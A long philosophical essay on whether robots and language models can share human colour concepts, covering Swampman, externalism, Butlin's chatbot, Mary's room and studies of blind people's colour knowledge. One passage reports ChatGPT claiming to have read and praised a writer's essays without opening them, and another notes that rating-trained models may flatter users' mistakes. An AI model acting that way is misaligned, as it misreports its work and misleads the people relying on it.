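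### Two robots with the same insides

If the past helps to fix content, two systems could be alike in every present respect and still mean different things. Davidson imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, a physical duplicate of himself. Philosophers call this creature Swampman. It seems to recognise Davidson's friends and to have his memories, and it answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson held that it has no thoughts, because it has never interacted with the things it seems to think about.

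Lightning could strike a scrapyard and leave a duplicate of the colour-naming robot. Both robots would put the same limes into the same crate, and an engineer who opened them up would find the same settings. On Davidson's view, the robot with the right history may mean green by "green", while its duplicate doesn't yet mean anything. If he is right, we can't establish that a robot has the concept of green just by watching it and examining its circuits, because we also need to know its history.

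Many philosophers take this verdict to refute any theory that leads to it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* makes their case by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to point out that Swampman, too, has eyes, hands and senses, and laughs when tickled. Other objections don't rely on sympathy. If the duplicate robot brings you the green cup when you ask for it, the obvious explanation is that it took that cup to be green. That explanation predicts what the duplicate will do next as well as it predicts what the original will do. The historical view also makes it oddly impossible to detect when the duplicate's words start to have meaning. After a few weeks of sorting limes, it would presumably have enough history to mean something by "green", but nothing it said or did would have to change.

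Those who explain concepts by history and function can reply that Swampman will never exist, and that a theory about real creatures and machines needn't fit our reactions to him. They can add that a piece of metal that fell from the sky and happened to be shaped like a corkscrew would open bottles but wouldn't be for opening them. This is a fair point, but having the concept of green may be more like being able to open bottles than like being for opening them.

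The historical verdict is much more convincing about some thoughts than others. Swampman can't remember Davidson's schooldays, because he wasn't there. It is hard to see how he could think of a particular friend of Davidson's when he has never met her or heard of her. Davidson also required a causal history for general thoughts, such as thoughts about squid or sawdust. That makes some sense for squid, because there could be other animals that look just like squid, and then it would matter which kind a speaker had learned the word from.

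Green seems different, because it is hard to imagine a colour that looks exactly like green to everyone in every light and isn't green. The duplicate robot can distinguish green things from blue ones from its first moment. If it calls a white card "green" under a green lamp, it will take the card to the window and correct itself, so it can recognise a mistake when it has almost no past. A history therefore seems more important for knowing who Luke is than for knowing what green is. A robot that somebody actually builds will have a past, though, and much of it is likely to consist of other people's uses of the word "green".

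## Borrowing concepts from a community of speakers

Most English speakers have words for things they couldn't pick out themselves. Hilary Putnam's example, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, was elms and beeches. Suppose a man who knows only that elms and beeches are trees points at an elm and says, "This is a beech." We take his statement to be false. So his word "beech" applies to beeches and not to elms, although he knows nothing that distinguishes the two. Putnam explained this by proposing that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for, which he called the division of linguistic labour.

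### Elms, water and arthritis

Putnam's other famous case is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. This liquid looks, tastes and behaves exactly like water. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about the stuff they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. On Earth, the word already referred to H2O before chemists analysed the liquid. They discovered what water was, which they couldn't have done if they had simply given the word a new meaning.

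In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years, and knows a good deal about it, tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he must have had the concept of arthritis all along. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and the same history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There his remark is true, and the thought he expresses isn't about arthritis, even though the only difference is how the people around him use the word.

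If these externalist arguments are right, two people can share a concept even if one of them knows very little about what it applies to. But there may be a limit to how little that person can know. Putnam's speaker at least knows that an elm is a tree, and some philosophers think that someone who understands too little doesn't share the concept at all.

A botanist can tell a whole village that its elms are really beeches. Colour scientists don't have this authority over colour words, so they can't tell everybody that limes aren't green. Someone unsure about "green" defers instead to ordinary people with normal sight who look at the thing in good light.

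### A chatbot with patients

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied externalism to machines in 2021. He compared GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words, with an imagined medical chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Both take in and produce only text, so neither has ever seen a rash. Butlin concluded that the chatbot could have the human concepts of skin, red and a rash, but GPT-3 could not.

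Butlin's reason was that the chatbot and GPT-3 have different functions, and like Millikan and Dretske he thought that content depends on function. The chatbot's function is to recommend the right treatment. The most likely way for it to do this is to build a record of the patient's condition, for instance that there is a red patch on her calf and that she lives in the tropics. Its advice will probably be good if the record is accurate and bad if it isn't, so the record represents skin and redness. GPT-3's function is to continue a text in a probable way. Butlin argued that to do this it needs to represent words and their order, so it can represent the word "skin" but not skin.

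Butlin argued that GPT-3 can answer factual questions without representing what they are about. It got 64.3 per cent right on a trivia test without being shown any examples first, but he replied that it could name the king who came before John, for instance, because sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. A system that relies on common sentences would also be likely to repeat common misconceptions. People can use GPT-3 to get medical advice, just as they can use a brick to hold a door open, but neither was made for that purpose. Butlin thought that only the functions that shaped a system could give its states their content, so on his view this use of GPT-3 does not give its states content about medicine.

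This part of his argument is weaker than the part about the chatbot. He infers that the chatbot would represent skin because that is the most likely way for it to do its job. But a system predicting the next word in a story about a man who paints his green door red may also do best by tracking the door's colour. Knowing that engineers trained a system to predict text doesn't tell us what it came to represent in order to do so.

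Butlin's second requirement is that the system must be able to recombine its representations. If it can think that the skin is red and that the plant is green, it must also be able to think that the skin is green and that the plant is red. Elisabeth Camp has pointed out that a creature might meet this requirement in a weak way, by representing a blue fruit only when it sees one. A good medical chatbot would do more. When a patient mentions a rash, it might hypothesize that she has shingles and choose questions to test this, so it would be representing something that nobody had told it. Block's look-up machine fails the requirement because its entries have no parts that it could recombine.

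### How the chatbot's concepts could be ours

Butlin argued that the chatbot would have the human concept of a rash, despite never having perceived one, because it would belong to a community of speakers who have. He gave three accounts of how speakers share concepts through language and argued that all three would apply to a chatbot.

On Putnam and Burge's account, people who know little defer to those who know more. Suppose the chatbot calls a felt-tip pen mark a tattoo, and the patient corrects it. If the chatbot then changes how it uses both the word and the concept, it defers to her, just as the man with the sore thigh deferred to his doctor.

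Laura and François Schroeter put less weight on experts. They hold that people's concepts belong to a common tradition when those people treat them as obviously about the same thing. Butlin acquired a concept of prairie style, a kind of architecture, just by learning that there was a style with that name. According to Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, a concept is about whatever its owner uses it to keep track of, and other people can help with the tracking. If I know a curlew is nearby only because you tell me when you hear one, my concept is still about curlews. The chatbot would keep track of headaches in the same way, through what patients say.

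It would be in roughly the reverse position to Burge's patient, knowing what the textbooks say about headaches but never able to have one. Butlin thought that such differences needn't prevent understanding. He mentioned Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, who can certainly understand the sentence "Smith kicked the winning penalty". But Clark has presumably watched people kick balls. The example shows that someone can have a concept of an action they can't perform, though not that they can have it without perceiving anything at all.

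Sharing a concept may also take more than referring to the same thing. Brian Loar described two people watching a man being interviewed on television. They see the same man on the train every morning but don't realise it is him. One says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television, and the other thinks she means the man on the train. They are thinking of the same man, but the listener has misunderstood. Butlin replied, following Simon Prosser, that this rarely happens with ordinary shared words. If you tell me that beeches are native to Britain, I don't first have to work out which trees you call "beeches". Likewise, a robot that is told a leaf is green can conclude that it is green without first checking whether your "green" is the same as its own.

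### Assistants that see and act

Today's AI assistants fall on both sides of Butlin's division. They begin as systems that predict text, but developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks such as writing code that works. Many accept photographs, and some can operate a web browser or other software. On Butlin's view, a model's function depends on what this training selected for. A model has a medical function if developers adjusted it until its diagnoses were right, but not if a company merely put a text predictor on a hospital's website, however many patients consult it.

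*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings can connect a model's outputs with real states of affairs, even though the model has no direct access to them. The paper is right that a rater who knows the answer can reward a true reply and penalise a false one, but raters don't always reward the truth. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite research in which people without expert knowledge often preferred a reply that convincingly supported a user's mistake. A model trained on such ratings may have acquired the function of pleasing its readers as well as describing the world.

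Photographs make a bigger difference for colour words. An assistant that has learned to answer questions about photographs will get a question about a traffic light wrong if it mistakes red for green. Its task depends on colours, and it doesn't have to rely on anyone's description of them. It is therefore a better candidate for having the concept of green than Butlin's chatbot.

Using tools adds less to a language model's grasp of words than one might expect. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an assistant that deletes a file and then can't open it, which gives it feedback on its use of the word "delete". But they note that such feedback mostly arrives as more text and changes the model itself only if developers train it further on records of the episode. They know of no study that has tested whether acting through tools changes how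 a model represents what its words are about.

### Whether a language model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen asked a narrower question than Butlin's. They wanted to know whether the words a language model produces refer to anything, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. They began by adapting another of Putnam's examples. At a picnic, you notice that some ants have left a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it.

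Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who first hears of Peano in a one-sentence article that mistakenly says something about him that is true of Gödel. This is the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano. His word still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They then imagine a language model trained on the same article. Critics say that the model can't refer to Peano because it was trained only on strings of letters. But those strings have the same history as the ones Luke read, and Luke didn't need to know that history to refer to Peano.

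Whether the model's words refer would therefore depend on whether it belongs to the same linguistic community as Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen offer no decisive argument that it does, though they think it looks more like Luke than like the ants. They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen on which he reads and types text. If Izzy learns to use the screen as other people do, and types "Get me out of here!", most of us would accept that he has joined our community and that his words refer to things outside. The case is persuasive, but Izzy is human, so we assume from the start that he can think. It suggests that isolation wouldn't stop a thinker's words from referring, but leaves open whether a language model thinks.

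Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already defended an externalist view of AI in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They thought that philosophers had fitted the usual theories too closely to human beings. They proposed that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of what it received under the name "Peano" came from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of the information is false and the system intends nothing.

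Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned under that name, a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. This problem is serious for names but less so for "green", because uses of the word that come from green things probably far outnumber those that come from golf courses, political parties and inexperienced recruits.

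In later work, from 2025, Cappelen and Dever imagine the AI assistant Claude answering that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and they accept that the sentence has its ordinary meaning. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever conclude that the philosophy of language must be completely rethought so that it no longer centres on human speakers. Stone and Stojnić agree about the sentence but see no need for such a rethinking. In their view, meaning is "a low bar", and the conventions that give people's sentences meaning also give meaning to a chatbot's, whether or not it has a mind.

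### Intending to speak as others do

Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, added that somebody who learns a name from another person must intend to use it for the same thing. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but you aren't talking about him. A warehouse robot could also fail to meet this condition if its owner programmed it to say "green" when a parcel is for Leeds. It would have got the word from an English speaker, but it wouldn't be using it to mean green.

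Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from Kripke's condition that a history of contact with other people's words isn't enough to borrow them. Their objection also bears on the argument that the robot has our colour concepts, which starts from the premise that it uses "green" and "red" intentionally. If the robot can borrow "green" only by intending to use it as others do, it must already be able to have intentions, so its membership of a community can't show that it means anything by the word. But the community can still help to settle what the robot means, if it means something. That is useful to anyone who grants the premise but suspects that the robot means something slightly different by "green" than we do.

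Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary but think it must be modest. Children can refer to things without having thoughts about reference or linguistic communities, and it would be unfair to require more of machines. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have even this modest intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention needn't be explicit. They think it consists in the way a speaker's concepts explain her words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window and mistakes it for the flying animal, though everyone else can see what it is. If she says that a bat is stuck there, she says something false, because her thought was about the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing that could play the part of Sita's concept. It breaks text into numbered fragments, and "bat" gets the same number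 whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That detail doesn't support their conclusion. The fragments start with the same numbers, but the model then adjusts its representation of each one to fit the words around it. So it represents "green" differently in a sentence about limes than in one about a nervous recruit. This may not amount to having two concepts, but we can't rule that out just because the two words are spelled the same.

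*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) offers some evidence that language models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and the model can't have borrowed that reference if nobody had called him Marion Starlight before. The simplest explanation is that it intended the name to stand for him.

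Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. For them, the Marion Starlight conversation is direct evidence of an intention. But Block's look-up machine could produce the same conversation, and intentions would seem to explain its replies just as well. The conversation is therefore better evidence if we also know that the model didn't retrieve a stored answer.

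A simpler way to test whether the robot defers to other speakers is to tell it that most people would call a cup turquoise when it has called it green, and see what changes. Accepting the correction proves little, since a spell-checker does the same when someone adds a word to its dictionary. The evidence is stronger if the robot also fetches a different cup when next asked for a green one, withdraws what it had concluded from the first cup being green, and asks about a similar shade before calling it green, because it is then treating other people's use of the word as a standard for its own.

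### Words that refer without a thinker

Even if a machine's words refer to things, the machine may not understand them. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a page of a biography of Shakespeare falls out of its binding and into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though the photocopier has no concept of him or of anything else. They argue that a language model's new sentences could have meaning in the same second-hand way, because the model takes its words from meaningful text and combines them in ways that depend on what made that text intelligible. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly accepts that a model's training data may connect its words with earlier human uses, but finds that this connection does not fully describe the model.

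Stone and Stojnić discuss a real conversation that shows how a system can produce meaningful sentences without understanding them. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would, and later praised one as stunning, but it hadn't opened any of them. Its sentences were false because they had their ordinary meaning, but that meaning is no evidence that the system understood what reading an essay involves.

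Externalists can accept all this, because they needn't claim that inherited reference is enough for having a concept. Unlike a photocopier, Putnam's speaker can wonder whether the elm in his street is dying, and infer that if it falls, a tree will have fallen. Butlin likewise required his chatbot to represent things and recombine its representations before he brought in the language community. On this view, other speakers can help something think about elms only if it can already think.

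### A robot that can sort and a system that can't

The colour-naming robot needs other speakers less than Putnam's man needs tree experts, because it can tell green things from red ones by itself. It needs them mainly to settle doubtful shades and to correct for the peculiarities of its own senses. The robot with the infrared-sensitive camera, for instance, needn't mean "red or hot" by "red". If it learns that people don't call hot stove plates red, and then treats its infrared signal as misleading, it is more like Burge's patient, in that it already had our concept of red but held a mistaken belief about stoves.

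A text-only system is connected to colour only through the people who wrote its training text. Imagine a planet where grass, limes and leaves are red, and people call that colour "green". The other colours and their names are switched to match, and nobody on either planet has written about wavelengths, so that planet's books read exactly like ours. If engineers train the same program separately on each planet's books, they get two identical systems. By Putnam's reasoning about water, "green" refers to green in our system's output and to red in the other system's.

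Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case, a language with English grammar but quite different meanings, to argue that a language model isn't sensitive to meaning at all. But people on Earth and Twin Earth were just as alike before anyone knew any chemistry, and their words still referred to different liquids. So the two systems being identical doesn't prove that their words refer to nothing. It does show that neither system could discover which colour its word refers to, whereas the robot would notice the difference as soon as it saw the other planet's grass.

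On Butlin's criteria, a text-only system might have the concept of green if its job were, for instance, to advise growers when to pick their tomatoes, using the descriptions they type in. It would have to represent the colour of the fruit to give good advice, and the growers could correct its use of the word "green". A system that only predicts text would have a much weaker claim to the concept, unless predicting text had led it to represent colours.

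Even the tomato adviser would be borrowing more of its concepts than anyone does in the classic cases. The man who can't recognise an elm can recognise a tree or a dog, and Burge's patient knows what pain feels like. Each is ignorant about one thing but has first-hand knowledge of many others. A text-only system has no first-hand knowledge of anything outside its text, and among these examples only Izzy, who is imaginary, is in the same position. Externalism makes it reasonable to think that the system could share our concept of green, but the cases that make externalism convincing don't show that anyone could borrow all their concepts at once.

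The division of linguistic labour also requires some speakers who can tell which things a word applies to. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of what happens to a community's use of words once the output of language models becomes part of it. If that question arises for colour words, text-only systems may come to defer partly to one another, although none of them can check whether a lime is green. The robot can check, so a colour-blind shopper could rely on it to tell him which jumper is green.

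## Whether colour concepts require seeing colours

A robot that tells a colour-blind shopper which jumper is green may still lack something that other shoppers have, since it perhaps only detects the green that they see. Robinson thought that a robot without sensations could understand "sick bay" but not fully understand "pain". In his National Humanities Center essay, he wrote that at best it would know that pain, whatever it is, is something people go to great lengths to avoid.

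Robinson's essay doesn't classify "red", and whether the colour-naming robot shares the human concept depends on whether the word is like "sick bay" or like "pain". If it is like "sick bay", the robot can have the concept by using the word as people do, even if it feels nothing. If it is like "pain", the robot knows only that "red" names some property that ripe tomatoes have and limes lack.

### Is "red" more like "pain" or "sick bay"?

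"Red" is like "sick bay", and unlike "pain", in two respects. First, a tomato in a dark cellar is still red though nobody can see it, whereas Robinson thinks a pain that nobody feels is impossible. Second, people can be wrong about colours in a way that they can't be wrong about pains. In Sellars's story, a necktie seller was right about how a tie looked but wrong about its colour, and his customer showed him this by taking him outside.

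But people can detect red only by looking, whereas they can find a sick bay by following the signs, smelling the disinfectant or touching a bed. Which things look the same colour also depends on human eyes.

*Health as a Secondary Property* explains that the retina has three kinds of cone cell, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum, and that the colour we see depends on the balance of their responses. Light of a single yellow wavelength can therefore look the same as a mixture of red and green light, though an animal with different cones might see them as different colours. The location of a ship's sick bay, by contrast, does not depend on what eyes the crew have.

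So colours depend on people in a way that sick bays don't, but that doesn't mean only someone who sees colours can have colour concepts. Whether bathwater is too hot for a baby depends on babies' skin, but a nurse can find out with a thermometer. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, McDermott takes up Dennett's suggestion that colour may have no better description than "the property the human color vision system tracks". A robot with filters like our cones could track that property too.

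Scientists also disagree about whether colours are in things. *Colors and Things* argues that logically they are not, but that for biological purposes they are, since colours help animals and people tell things apart. The biological answer is enough for a robot that picks tomatoes. The case for grouping "red" with "pain" rests instead on what someone who has never seen red seems to lack.

### What Mary learns

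Christopher Peacocke gave the most precise version of the claim that the concept of red requires experience. He counts red as an observational concept, one that a thinker can apply to a thing just because of how it looks. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he set two conditions for having the concept. When a tomato looks red to someone who takes the light and her eyes to be normal, she must be disposed to judge, for that reason, that it is red. She must also be disposed to judge that a tomato she can't see is red if she thinks it has whatever physical property makes things look red.

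The definition seems circular, because it uses "looks red" to explain the concept of red. Peacocke avoided this by describing the experience as a feature of a region of the visual field, an experience a baby could have without any concepts. Neither a robot without experiences nor a person blind from birth can meet the first condition. But Peacocke allowed that people can have thoughts about red without fully meeting his conditions if they defer to others, as Burge's patient did about arthritis. On his account, a blind woman who thinks her coat is red is thinking about red, though her grasp of the concept is incomplete.

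In 1982, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

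The relevant question for the robot is whether Mary had the concept of red before she left her room, and it seems that she did. She believed there that ripe tomatoes are red, and she doesn't have to give up or reinterpret that belief when she sees one. She could also wonder what red looked like, which required her to be able to think about red. Yet outside she can think that red is *this* colour, and this is new information to her. By Peacocke's own test for telling concepts apart, she has gained a new concept of a colour she could already think about.

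Dennett thought Mary would know more than the story allows for. In his version, somebody tries to trick her with a blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she has already worked out how blue and yellow things would affect her. Perhaps somebody who knew every physical fact could do this. But his reply doesn't help much with people or robots that know less, and Mary's new way of thinking about red would still differ from her old one even if she could predict when she would use it.

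Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined a similar woman, Marianna, who leaves her black-and-white surroundings for rooms full of coloured patterns but sees no tomatoes, leaves or sky. She now knows what each colour looks like but not which one people call "red", and she might even guess that the red patch is the colour of the sky. So having a concept of red by its look is different from having a concept of it as the colour of tomatoes. Mary in her room had only the second, while Marianna can have the first without knowing that it is a concept of the same colour.

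### When two people see red differently

John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. Both would call the marigold yellow, and neither would ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. In a red-green version, tomatoes look to Bob the way limes look to Ann, but both learned to call tomatoes "red", and both stop at red lights.

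People's agreement about colours doesn't show that colours look the same to all of them. According to *Perceptual Categories Derived from Reid's "Common Sense" Philosophy*, everyone with three kinds of cone calls light of about 580 nanometres yellow, although the proportions of the three kinds vary enormously between people. They also put pure spectral lights in the same order, to within a few nanometres.

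A complete swap might be easier to detect than Locke supposed. Darkened yellow looks brown, while darkened blue still looks blue, so a person who saw yellow things as blue might reveal the swap when he compared shades. But a small difference between Ann and Bob would be much harder to detect and would still raise the problem. If the way red looks is part of the concept, they have different concepts and aren't really agreeing when both say that a tomato is red. Nobody could then be sure of sharing a colour concept with anyone else.

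That is a strong reason to think the concept expressed by the public word doesn't include how the colour looks to each person. Wittgenstein made the point with a story in which everybody has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might all contain different things, or nothing, and people could still use the word together. Likewise, if "red" has a use among people like Ann and Bob, its meaning can't depend on how red things look to each of them.

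One can also fix the public concept of red by the property in the tomato. Fred Adams took a view of this kind in the National Humanities Center discussion, where he held that when he tastes coffee, he experiences its chemical composition, not something only in his mind. Robinson replied that the taste lacks the complexity of molecules. This is a reasonable objection to identifying tastes with molecules, but it doesn't affect the claim that "red" is a word for something about tomatoes.

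Ann and Bob share the public concept, and Mary had it in her room, whether it is fixed by use or by the property in things. Mary later gained an additional concept, which picks out red by how it looks to her. This seems the best description of her case, because it explains how she keeps her old belief about tomatoes and also learns something. It implies that most sighted people have two concepts where they seem to have one, though they rarely notice because they nearly always use them together. A robot that feels nothing could share the public concept with us but lack the one that depends on how red looks.

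### A robot that says "I see the red things"

Whether a robot would lack the other concept depends on whether it would have sensations. In the 2011 discussion of Robinson's essay, Jacob Berger defined sensations as the states that enable a creature to tell things apart by its senses. His sensations of red, he wrote, enable him to distinguish red from other colours. He agreed that a thermostat has no sensations, but his reason was that it detects so little and does so little with the result. He thought a robot that could do far more, and say "I see the red things", would have a conscious sensation.

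David Rosenthal held a similar view. Experiments on subliminal perception show that people can perceive things without being conscious of doing so, and he concluded that sensations needn't be conscious. He therefore explained sensations by their role in perception. If a robot's detection is elaborate enough, the states that make it possible may be sensations, though Rosenthal thought we would need a further theory to determine which of them were conscious.

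Robinson rejected both views. He thinks of sensations as conscious episodes, so for him there are no unconscious ones. People begin to perspire before they feel warm, because the body detects the rise in temperature and responds without causing any sensation. He then considered three possibilities for a machine that matches our discriminations at roughly our speed:

- Only a brain can do it, so there could be no such robot.
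- Another device can do it by reproducing the patterns of activity that accompany sensations in brains. Such a robot would have a good claim to sensations.
- A device can do it in some quite different way. Robinson saw "no plausibility at all" in the idea that this one would have sensations, because complicated behaviour doesn't explain how a feeling comes into the world.

Robinson was right that a device could in principle report differences without feeling anything. But Berger had asked for an independent reason to deny that the robot has a sensation, and Robinson's reason is that the robot doesn't work as we do. That is evidence only if sensations depend on how the brain works and not merely on what it achieves, which is the point in dispute. Subliminal perception doesn't settle the dispute either, because people in those experiments don't say they see anything, and Berger's robot does.

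Robinson's own theory of sensations also makes it hard to treat "red" like "pain". He believes that brain activity causes sensations but that sensations cause nothing. Adams compared sensations, on this view, to the oil light on a dashboard, which comes on when the oil is low but has no effect on the engine. If so, the sensation of red has no effect on when a sighted person says "red" or on what she infers from it. The sensation could hardly give the public word its meaning if, as Robinson argued, words get their meanings from their place in a network of detection, inference and action. The same reasoning counts against his exception for "pain", unless fully understanding that word requires more than grasping its public meaning.

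McDermott described in more detail what a robot might say about how colours look to it. The robot's colour vision has three filters that match the human cones, and it judges colours to be similar in roughly the same way people do. It can report these similarities, but it has no access to the filters behind them. It learns to use "green" for anything that looks like tree leaves. Shown two pictures, it says that only the second contains a green house. Asked how it knows, it points at the house and says "look!" If a philosopher presses it, it can say only that the house looks like other green things, and it can't analyse the likeness further.

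McDermott argued that this unanalysable something plays the same role in the robot as the look of green does in a human mind, and that the robot would believe its experiences had such qualities. He also claimed that human consciousness is nothing more than this, which Robinson would deny. Even if Robinson is right, the robot has much in common with Mary. If engineers taught it about colours from books and then switched on its camera, it would gain a way of recognising green that it couldn't put into words. A robot built to read the three filter values as numbers would think about the look of green quite differently from us, even if it sorted limes just as well.

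William Lycan's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* supports Berger's argument from behaviour. Lycan pointed out that a child can tell that other people have feelings without knowing what is inside them. He concluded that an android's behaviour is also evidence of feelings, and that anyone who rejects this evidence must find a relevant difference between androids and people. Douglas Long answered that behaviour expresses pain only if it arises from a creature's own needs, which a manufactured robot doesn't have. His answer is more convincing for pain than for colour, because pain matters through its effect on the creature that has it, while a creature can see that a book is red without needing anything from the book.

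### What people blind from birth know about colours

People blind from birth have never seen red, whereas philosophers may never agree on whether Berger's robot has. Locke thought that no explanation could make a person blind from birth understand colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts that he supposed a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to name the flowers' texture.

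Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published evidence against this in 1985. They studied a blind child called Kelli, who knew at four that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive it, according to *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025). A child who knows this can't think that yellow is a texture, because she could feel a texture. One such child is enough to show that Locke's mistake isn't inevitable.

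Other studies tested adults, and their results differ a good deal depending on whether the researchers asked which colours are alike, what colours things have, or why things have those colours.

Blind adults are good at judging which colours are alike. Marmor in 1978 and Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper in 1992 studied this by turning similarity judgments into a map. *Spontaneous eye movements reflect the representational geometries of conceptual spaces* describes the method as used with sighted people. Each person rates how similar two colours are on a scale from 1 to 9, and a computer then places the colours on the map so that similar ones are close together. Sighted people's ratings produce a rough circle, the colour wheel.

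Saysani and colleagues returned to the question in 2018. Hauptman and colleagues cite all three studies as evidence that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of how colours resemble one another. Blind people know, for instance, that red is closer to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

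Someone can know how colours resemble one another without knowing which is which. If colours are arranged in a circle by similarity, rotating or flipping the circle doesn't change the distances between them, so somebody who knew only the distances might have red where we have green. To know where each colour belongs, a person also has to know the colours of some actual things, such as strawberries and grass.

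Blind people know much less about this. Kim and colleagues gave 20 people blind from birth the names of 30 animals on Braille cards and asked them to sort the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Twenty sighted people did the same with printed cards. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often people in each group put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated.

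| Sorting by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.35 |

Sighted people put the pig with the flamingo because both are pink, and the gorilla with the crow because both are black. The blind group's sorting showed no such colour groups. Blind people also agreed little with each other on colour, with an average correlation of 0.18 between one blind person and the rest of the blind group, compared with 0.53 among sighted people.

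The result is surprising because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. When sighted people named their piles, they agreed far more on words for colours than on words for shapes. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

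Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* that what sighted people say does little to help blind people learn these colours. That would make sense, since people seldom mention a colour that everyone present can see. When sighted people do state a colour often enough, blind people learn it. Hauptman and colleagues note, for example, that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow.

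Ignorance of this kind doesn't show that blind people lack colour concepts. A sighted person who doesn't know what colour flamingos are can still have the concept of pink, and even a wrong guess about their colour requires some colour concept.

Blind and sighted people differ much less in their knowledge of why things have their colours than in their knowledge of which colours things have. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while practically all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books were less likely to be.

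The researchers then described an imaginary island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems used for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants had to guess whether the next object of the same kind would be the same colour. Neither group could have remembered the answer, yet their judgements were again similar. When asked why natural things have their colours, about a third of each group said they just are that way, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention, and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

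Hauptman and colleagues extended this work by asking how many colours a thing was likely to have. They tested 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people on 60 manufactured objects matched in pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Both groups expected an object to have more colours when colours help it serve its purpose. A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours "grab a kid's attention", while a sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful.

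The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for the sighted participants' estimates. Sight still helped, perhaps because sighted people can remember particular books. But the blind participants, unlike Locke's man who merely repeats that marigolds are yellow, had a theory of what colours are for and could apply it to things nobody had described to them.

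### Knowing a colour and using it

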